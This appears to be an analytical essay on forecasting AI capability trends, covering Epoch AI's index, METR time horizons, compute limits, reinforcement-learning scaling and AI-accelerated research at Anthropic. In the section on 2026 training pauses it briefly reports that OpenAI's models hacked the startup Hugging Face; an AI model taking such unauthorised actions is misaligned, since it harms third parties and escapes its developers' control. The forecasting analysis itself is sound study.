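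A different objection is that some questions have no trend line to extend. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but argues that it fails for tasks AI can't do at all. His example is a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. Someone extending the trends of that year would have forecast better versions of the abilities in the table and missed those three.

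Low scores are a poor guide to future scores. Suppose a system's score on a test has risen from 0 to 1% in two years. It will reach 50% after another 98 years if it rises in a straight line, but in a little over three years if the odds of success double every six months. A forecaster can't tell from two scores near zero which curve is right.

For such tasks Erdil would reason from the human brain, which proves that they are possible with a certain amount of computation. He thinks AI developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that they have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far, and that finding such an algorithm could take anywhere from that amount to 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. He spreads the probability evenly over the powers of ten in between and expects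 the total computation used to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. That is three powers of ten out of fifteen, or 20%, which he halves to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

Erdil's objection is sound, but it does not make his alternative accurate. The 20% figure assumes that the probability is spread evenly. The same method would give 30% if the upper limit were 10⁴⁰, and 16% if the search had to start from 10²⁶. A forecaster who uses such a figure is not overriding a trend model in Meehl's sense, because no trend model exists for a task on which every system has scored zero.

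## Have new training methods or architectures broken AI trends so far?

Many AI abilities have a measured trend, and the main candidates for having broken one are the transformer and reasoning models. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of steps before answering. In this training, a model attempts a problem many times, and software strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

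Progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The transformer's effect is harder to see, although it may have been larger.

### What the transformer added

Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, which process a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. A transformer directly compares the words in a passage with one another, so developers can process many words at once and spread the training over many chips.

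To compare two designs, researchers ask how much more computation the older one would need to do equally well. If an LSTM needs ten times as much computation to predict text as accurately as a transformer, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is 10.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the transformer's efficiency gain from the published results of 103 transformers and 127 other models. Their median estimate was 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Over nine years, better algorithms of all kinds had made training about 20,000 times more efficient. Such gains multiply, so their shares must be compared as logarithms. Log 7.2 is about a fifth of log 20,000, which makes the transformer equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Even a 45.7-fold gain would equal only about three and a half years, well short of the ten that AI Impacts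 requires for a moderate jump. Ho and colleagues also found no clear slowdown after the transformer's release, though one might expect a slowdown if the transformer had been a single lucky discovery.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate a much larger gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, 352-fold at the amounts of computation developers used in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of the 20,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for all algorithms together. They explain that the transformer's gain depends on the amount of computation. If the gain were 7-fold in a small training run and doubled with every tenfold increase in computation, it would be 224-fold in a run 100,000 times larger.

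This would explain how a single invention could produce a smooth trend. Developers adopted the transformer within a few years, but its advantage kept growing as they trained larger models. A chart of efficiency would then show no jump in 2017, even if most of the later rise came from the transformer.

Researchers usually assume that a better algorithm multiplies the value of computation by the same factor at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) accept in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this assumption is wrong, because past improvements have mostly favoured large training runs. They also describe an extreme alternative in which an improvement has no effect until developers have enough computation to use it.

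If Ho and colleagues are right, many inventions produced the trend, and it already includes one about as large as the transformer. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the trend depended mainly on one invention and on rapid growth in computation, so it could slow if that growth slows. Their result also suggests that a new architecture with a modest advantage that grows with scale could matter more than one with a large advantage in a small experiment.

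The two best-known series on AI ability cannot show whether the transformer caused a break, because both begin after transformers became standard and so already include their effect. METR's begins in 2019 with GPT-2, and Epoch AI's analysis begins in December 2021.

### The jump in Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table shows some of the record scores in the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026.

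| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The record rose by 3.8 points in the fifteen months to June 2024, and then by 6.6 points in less than three months. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

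Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, looked for a break in the 17 records from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the break, tried 5,000 possible dates, and kept the one with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an increase of about 85%, which Epoch AI rounds up to 90% in its summary. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

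The researchers penalised the two-line model for its extra flexibility, and the data still favoured a break, by about 13 to 1 under one standard penalty and 6 to 1 under a stricter one. That is fairly good evidence for a series of 17 points, but not overwhelming, because they searched so many dates for a break.

The estimated date of the speed-up falls five months before the first reasoning model was released, which is a problem for the view that reasoning models caused it. Even the 90% interval, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ends before that release. Taken literally, the fit implies that progress sped up before anyone outside the laboratories could use a reasoning model.

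Part of the mismatch probably comes from the method. The fitted lines have to meet, so the fit can change slope but can't jump, and a jump in September would pull the bend to an earlier date. Epoch AI's newer analysis shows how far, because it fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The reasoning line rises about 7.8 points a year faster, so extended backwards, it meets the other line about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A jump and a steeper slope in September could therefore look like a bend in the spring.

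One of the 17 records also seems to have the wrong date. The earlier data give Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024, but the newer table gives the May version 127.2 and a September version 132.7. Replacing that record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refitting the lines moves the break by only about five weeks, to mid-May, so this error can't explain the mismatch.

Reasoning models could therefore have caused the acceleration despite its early date, but other evidence points to additional causes. Models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning also began to improve faster. Their record score rose by 1.4 points in the thirteen months to April 2024, and then by 10 points in the next eleven months, ending with GPT-4.5. Reasoning at length before answering can't explain those gains, because these models don't do it, though developers may have trained them with some of the same techniques as reasoning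 models.

### Testing the break by forecasting

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. A curve that fits the past only because it is flexible tends to fail such a test.

Of the four measures tested, three showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

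However, several other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the test does not show that there was a sudden break. It also does not isolate the cause, because within the same few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning, gave models more computation when answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI labels this whole group of changes "reasoning models".

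The fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line forecast the measure best, but only about a year of data predates reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check, such as writing a good legal argument.

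### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, where a task's length is the time skilled people need to do it. METR fits a curve to the system's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the system succeeds half the time. This is the system's time horizon.

In January 2026, METR estimated that the longest time horizon of AI models had doubled about every six and a half months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The data site Globaia gives a later figure of 129 days, based on METR's April 2026 data. That figure starts from 2023, and METR's January figure for the same starting year was almost identical, so the longer doubling time doesn't mean that growth had slowed. The choice of doubling time greatly affects forecasts. A horizon of 12 hours would grow to about 85 hours in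 a year if it doubled every 129 days, but to about 206 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 3.6-fold | About 43 hours |
| 129 days | 7-fold | About 85 hours |
| 89 days | 17-fold | About 206 hours |

Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change of tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added tasks to its test and re-estimated the time horizons of existing models. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to about 3.5 and GPT-5's rose from 137 minutes to about 213, although neither model had changed. The doubling time calculated from these two models alone is 187 days on the old tasks and 148 on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

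METR also corrected its statistical calculations in March 2026, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. That drop equals little more than a month's growth at the current pace, so the correction hardly affects the case for a faster trend. But it shows that a forecaster shouldn't read much into one model slightly above the trend line.

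Whether a model is above the trend can also depend on the required success rate. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend for tasks that models complete half the time, but roughly on the trend for tasks they complete 80% of the time.

METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so estimating it requires enough tasks of about that length and longer. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon is longer than nearly all the tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the estimate greatly. The uncertainty was already large at shorter horizons. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of just under five hours, with an interval from less than two hours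 to more than twenty.

In the spring of 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". A lower bound can't show whether a model is above the trend line or only on it, so METR's series has become much less useful for detecting new breaks in the trend.

### A leap on one benchmark

Single benchmarks are even more sensitive to how researchers run them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

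The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the puzzle and manages what the model can look back on. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher one came from a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Anyone comparing the 99.9% with another model's score on the standard harness would mistake a change of software for a leap in the model's ability.

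A genuine leap on one test can also be weak evidence of a change in the general trend. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, about sixty times as much. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 5 was 6.6 points ahead of Opus 4.6. The two models were released five and a half months apart, so the gain was about 14 points a year, which is the usual pace. A forecaster who treated the leap on ARC-AGI-3 as a broken leg for the general trend would have raised the forecast needlessly.

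### Was 2024 a real change of slope?

The best evidence for a lasting change is that scores kept rising faster after the initial jump. Epoch AI's separate trend lines rise by about 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The initial jump of 4.7 points equalled only about nine months of growth at the old rate, and after two years the steeper slope had added more than three times as much. The earlier analysis used different data and a different method and also found a rise of about 15 points a year after the break, so the new pace does not depend on one way of fitting the line.

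The faster pace may still be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth in the time horizon will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computation. If a developer raises that share from 1% to 50%, the computation for reinforcement learning grows fiftyfold even if total computation stays the same. After that, it can at most double unless the total grows.

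Another possibility is that reasoning models were one more advance of the usual size. In Epoch AI's longer data, the record rose by 14.6 points between Gopher in December 2021 and GPT-3.5 in March 2022, more than twice the rise with o1-mini. But the early scores are very uncertain, with intervals of 82 to 110 for Gopher and 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5, so the true difference could be much smaller. GPT-4 was also about three points above the trend line for non-reasoning models when it came out. Growth was slow over the next year partly because other models were still catching up to GPT-4, and that slow year makes the later growth look more exceptional.

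This explanation fits the jump in September 2024 well, but the growth that followed less well. After an ordinary advance, the index should have returned to its old rate of growth, as in the earlier example of an invention worth 9 points. Instead, it kept growing at the faster rate for almost two years.

Part of the change could also come from what researchers measure. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same gain in ability as one from 115 to 130, because the distance between scores depends on the assumptions behind the index. It also argues that researchers choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do, so the benchmarks aren't an independent measure. METR's change of tasks and the steady line on WeirdML support this concern. Three measures show an acceleration, but they test similar skills, so their agreement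 is weaker evidence than it seems.

Measurement can explain some of the size of the change, but probably not all. METR's series already showed a faster trend after 2024 on the old tasks, and Epoch AI found that the series accelerated by 40% from October 2024. Progress in mathematics and programming most likely did speed up, with reinforcement learning and other changes in training contributing. It is still unclear how far the speedup extends to other kinds of work.

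A forecaster who kept to the old trend would have badly underestimated the ECI record for June 2026, which was 162.5. A line fitted in September 2024 to the records since GPT-4, leaving out the new reasoning models, would have predicted about 133. Extending the longer series at its old rate of 8.3 points a year would have predicted about 147.

But o1-mini was a much less obvious exception in September 2024 than a broken leg. Its scores were clearly high, but nobody could tell from them whether it was an outlier, a one-time jump or the start of faster growth. By December, o1 had added another 6 points, which made two large advances in a row, the signal AI Impacts generally waited for. Even then, someone who accepted the new level but assumed the old growth rate would have predicted about 152 for June 2026, still ten points too low. It took more data to show that the rate had changed too.

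Unlike earlier forecasters, today's forecasters have a slope that already includes the effects of reasoning models. Between September 2024 and June 2026, developers released many new models and repeatedly changed their training methods, yet the ECI stayed close to a straight line. So if a developer announces another improvement in reinforcement learning, that alone is no reason to expect the ECI to rise by more than 14 points a year.

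### New evidence from November 2026

A report that METR published on 5 November 2026 suggests that the slope may have changed again, at least at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express quotes their finding that scores on the company's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia gives the rates as about 15 points a year before the change and about 29 after it. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research and not to any single new architecture or training method.

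A company can improve faster than the field by catching up with it. Between early October 2025 and the following June, Anthropic's best score in Epoch AI's public data rose by 15.6 points while the overall record rose by 12.2, because Anthropic started 3.4 points behind the record and ended up holding it. When METR included other companies' models, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR thinks the lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind in 2025, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

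Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check much of the analysis.

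Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of growth was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the scores of newer, unreleased models rule this out. A forecaster who has only the public models' scores may therefore notice a break several months late.

The public record has since risen sharply as well. Globaia reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the ECI in November. Epoch AI's line from September had predicted 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the new score is at the top of that interval. The model also leads a separate index run by the company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, so its lead is probably not a quirk of Epoch AI's method.

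However, the 174 may not be on exactly the same scale as the prediction. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, and GPT-4 scores 122 in Globaia's figures, compared with 126 in the September data. If the recalculation stretched the scale, it accounts for part of the rise since September. To check for a break, a forecaster would need to refit the old line to the recalculated scores and wait for the next few records.

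## Do the breaks now predicted for AI pass the same test?

Some people expect AI progress to slow because computing power or good ideas will run short. Others expect it to speed up because AI systems have begun to do AI research. The broken-leg case raises four questions about each prediction. Is the fact behind it established? How firmly does that fact determine the outcome? Does the trend line already include the fact's usual effect? Does the prediction depend on a theory that informed people dispute?

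A prediction also needs a size and a date so that people can check it later. Epoch AI's line from September 2026 for the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, and its 90% interval for mid-November 2026 ran from about 3.5 points below the line to 6 above it. If the index rose at twice the line's pace in the year to November 2027, it would gain 28 points and end 14 above the line, well outside that range. At half the line's pace, it would gain 7 points and end only 7 below the line, so a forecaster may need two years to confirm a slowdown of that size.

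### Shortages of power and chips

Anyone can check whether a data centre has been built. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports, citing The Economist, that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. Larger models have produced much of the past progress, and developers need electricity and memory chips to train them.

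The paper's estimates can be used to work out roughly how much a shortage would matter. The index rises by about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training computation, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Growth of 4.5-fold a year adds about 10 points a year to the index.

| Yearly growth in training computation | Points from computation | Yearly gain if nothing else changes |
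|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 10 | 14 |
| 3-fold | 7 | 11 |
| 2-fold | 4.5 | 9 |
| None | 0 | 4 |

The numbers are not quite consistent. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, they should add 7 points, for a total of 17 instead of 14. The last row may also be too optimistic. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a halt in computation would reduce the gains from algorithms too.

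The link between cancelled projects and total computation is much less certain. A company can build elsewhere, and a cancelled project may be small compared with those that go ahead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year would give roughly 300-fold growth by late 2026. Growth is very rapid by either figure. Some waiting for chips and power was also normal in the years used to fit the line, so only a worse shortage than usual is a reason to lower the forecast.

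According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall from energy or chip limits unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. This is weak evidence against a stall, since a supply limit has little effect until developers reach it. METR looked for such limits directly in its November assessment and found no evidence of major obstacles in computation, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the work and has little confidence in its conclusion.

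A computing shortage should appear in capacity figures before it appears in the index. Capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If the doubling time has lengthened to 12 months by the end of 2027, and growth in training computation has slowed equally, a forecaster should lower the expected yearly gain from 14 points to about 9.

### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses in training are also well-established facts. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face. OpenAI said that one pause in August lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, without an end date. Anthropic said in August that it had suspended its riskier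 reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress adds about half a point and three months about 3.5 points. These figures are probably too high for a pause at one company, because its researchers can keep developing ideas and other companies can keep training. The pause at Anthropic did not stop all its large training runs. The Indian Express reports that the company completed one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October.

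A pause delays progress but need not change its rate afterwards. To change the rate, developers would have to slow down together for a long time. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. The slowdown has not yet happened, so a forecaster who lowers the trend line because of this support is predicting what companies and governments will do.

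If no leading developer completed a larger training run between January and June 2027, that would be clear evidence of a lasting break. Little movement in the index would not be enough, because the record rose by only 3.8 points in the fifteen months after GPT-4, when there was no such agreement.

### Diminishing returns from reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He bases this on a comparison of two ways developers have improved reasoning models, which are training them with more reinforcement learning and letting them reason for longer before answering. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to show that developers typically need 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation when answering.

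Since 10,000 is the square of 100, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning has only about the same effect as a threefold increase in reasoning. Once reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole training budget, at 4.5-fold a year, another 10,000-fold increase would take about six years. Ord concludes that most further gains from this method will require models to write far more reasoning for each answer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

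This is a better argument than most predictions of a break, because it identifies a cause that helped produce the recent slope and can't continue at the same rate. Someone who extends the line of 14 points a year assumes that something else will replace that cause.

But the evidence for the size of the effect is thin. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. If the cost of each word of reasoning fell tenfold a year, after two years a model could reason 100 times as long for the same price. Better training methods could also get more from the same computation, and nobody knows whether Ord's ratio applies to methods that developers haven't published.

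Ord expected growth to slow after 2026, so continued growth in 2026 does not refute him. His forecast would look right if the index gained no more than 14 points in total over 2027 and 2028, half what the line predicts, while computing capacity kept growing at its usual rate. A more direct test would hold the length of reasoning fixed. If new models in 2027 improve greatly when allowed to reason at length, but hardly at all when limited to the reasoning length of the 2026 models, longer reasoning is producing most of the gains.

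### Do language models need replacing?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence and that researchers need a different architecture. His best argument is that text captures the physical world poorly. A person can foresee what will happen if they push a glass off a table, and LeCun wants systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions from richer data than text.

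He has also argued in talks that a language model's mistakes accumulate because it writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in 1,000, this probability is 37% for 1,000 pieces but less than one in 20,000 for 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that a model can't notice and repair a mistake. Current models can run their code, read the error and try again, which is one reason they can finish programming tasks that take people hours.

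LeCun's claim is a weak reason to change the trend line. Everyone agrees on how language models produce text, but the conclusion that this limits what they can achieve depends on a disputed theory of intelligence. The line was also fitted to language models, so it already reflects any way this design has held them back so far. The claim may not conflict with the line anyway, because models could keep scoring higher in mathematics and programming without ever acquiring the abilities LeCun has in mind.

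Cunningham and colleagues describe that possibility when they distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from broad ones that matter across the economy. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research need not quickly lead to systems that excel at everything. If there were an architectural ceiling on the measured abilities, the index would instead gain less than 7 points a year through November 2028 while training computation still at least tripled every year. A chip shortage would then be an unlikely explanation for the slow gains.

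A successful replacement for today's designs could cause a break in the other direction. One hoped-for advance is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release. Today's models mostly keep the same parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, until developers train a new version. In 2025 Google researchers described Hope, a design that updates different parts of itself at different speeds, but the largest model they tested had only 1.3 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, also from 2025, replaces most of the transformer's comparisons between words with a calculation that takes less computing. With 48 billion parameters, it did better than a similar ordinary model. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, so neither result shows a gain at the largest scale.

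The earlier figure of 6.5 points gives a rough idea of how good a new design must be. A design that makes training twice as efficient adds 4.5 points, or about four months of ordinary progress, and a tenfold gain adds 15 points, or just over a year. Algorithms already become about three times as efficient each year, so a threefold gain over a year only matches the usual rate. To count as a real exception, a model with a documented new design would have to score at least 15 points above the line by the end of 2027, and its developers would have to show that an ordinary transformer trained with similar computation did much worse.

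### AI systems that do AI research

Amodei wrote in his September essay that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The phrase usually means that AI systems help build better ones, but METR (2026) notes that some writers count any feedback from a model's abilities to later improvements, while others require full autonomy or growth faster than exponential. Amodei's claim is nearly certain by the loosest definition and much more doubtful by the others.

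Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind Anthropic's best-known figure. The scale rates tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used internal records, including messages and documents, to estimate that 26% of its AI research and development was at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

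The company's stock market filing reports even larger changes. Claude's internal use, valued at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

These figures show that Anthropic uses AI heavily for research, but they measure activity. A team can write 45 times as much code without discovering 45 times as much. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast, the whole project still takes about half as long as before, because people have to do the other 45% at the old speed.

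Researchers' estimates of their productivity are also unreliable. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic employees who used its best unreleased model reported being about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

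### How much faster is Anthropic improving?

The rate of improvement in the models is better evidence. In its November report, METR estimated Anthropic's overall speed-up at about 2 times, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its technical card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher partly because it included newer, unreleased models.

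Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices in the analysis. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, so a company now improving twice as fast would improve only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. But METR thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

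Sceptics had reasonable grounds before this report. Todd judged in May that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September that OpenAI's models showed no clear improvement on tests based on the company's real research tasks. Such tests are closer to research than a count of lines of code is, but they can't rule out a speed-up at another company with newer models. METR had access to those newer models at Anthropic, so its estimate deserves more weight.

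Even so, METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

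A forecaster also has to avoid counting the speed-up twice. Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 points a year already includes AI's help, so someone who extends that line should not double it on the grounds that Claude leads more of the research. Someone who extends Epoch AI's line of 14 points a year has more reason to raise the forecast, but that line also includes the help AI gave researchers during the period it covers. An industry-wide break would be clear if the record for public models rose by at least 28 points in the year to November 2027.

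### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubled pace could be a single change of slope, like the one in 2024. It could also be the start of continuing acceleration, in which better models speed up research enough to produce still faster improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in staff, computation or other outside inputs.

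Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity is again 6.5, so the product exceeds 1 if each additional index point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

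Suppose researchers make algorithms 10% more efficient, which raises the index by about 0.65 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, the better models add almost 10% to it, which eventually produces another gain of about 10%, and the process can continue. If each point adds only 9%, the next gain is about 6%, the one after that is 3.4%, and later gains keep shrinking toward zero. Together with the original 10%, these gains add up to about 24%, so feedback can more than double the effect of an improvement without sustaining itself.

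The 9% is the paper's rough estimate for recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 index points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity by the time of Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point is rising. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough, but leave open that it may soon be.

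The later polls don't clearly change this. Reported productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best unreleased model. If Anthropic kept to its recent rate and gained about ten index points in the roughly four months between them, reported productivity rose about 7% per point. The increase per point would pass the threshold only if the newer model was less than five points ahead. The true effect on research is probably smaller than reported, because research also needs computation for experiments.

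AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, making training about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that step became free, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, so a spurt remains possible.

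*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a useful criterion. Each system in a sequence must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. A convincing test would randomly assign an older or newer model to research teams with equal computing budgets. If research output rose by at least 15% per index point across three successive models by the end of 2027, the loop would probably be strong enough to meet the criterion. Self-reports would not be adequate evidence, since one influential trial with early 2025 models found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

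### Growth faster than exponential

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially even without AI's help with research. A system that can do a day's work may need new skills to do a week's, such as planning and keeping track of what it has tried, but it may need fewer new skills to get from one month to two. Skilled people can also keep working on a project for almost any length of time, so a system that fully matched them would have an infinite time horizon, which growth with a constant doubling time never reaches.

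In one version of the project's model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next two take 3.6 and 3.24 months. Infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total, so the curve becomes vertical at that point.

Growth can also speed up forever without becoming infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that economic models have made such vertical growth look easier to reach than it is, and that people neglect growth that is faster than exponential but never vertical. For example, if successive doublings take 40/10, 40/11, 40/12 months and so on, each is shorter than the last, but the total time they take has no limit.

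| Time horizon compared with today | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes four months | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |
| Doublings take 40/10, 40/11, 40/12 months and so on | 10 times | About 225 times | About 15,000 times |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 10 times | About 420 times | About 4 million times |

The paper stresses how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. If developers need at least two months to train each new model before it can help with the next, they can complete at most six generations a year, however good the models become. Anthropic's latest unreleased models came one or two months apart, though their training runs may have overlapped.

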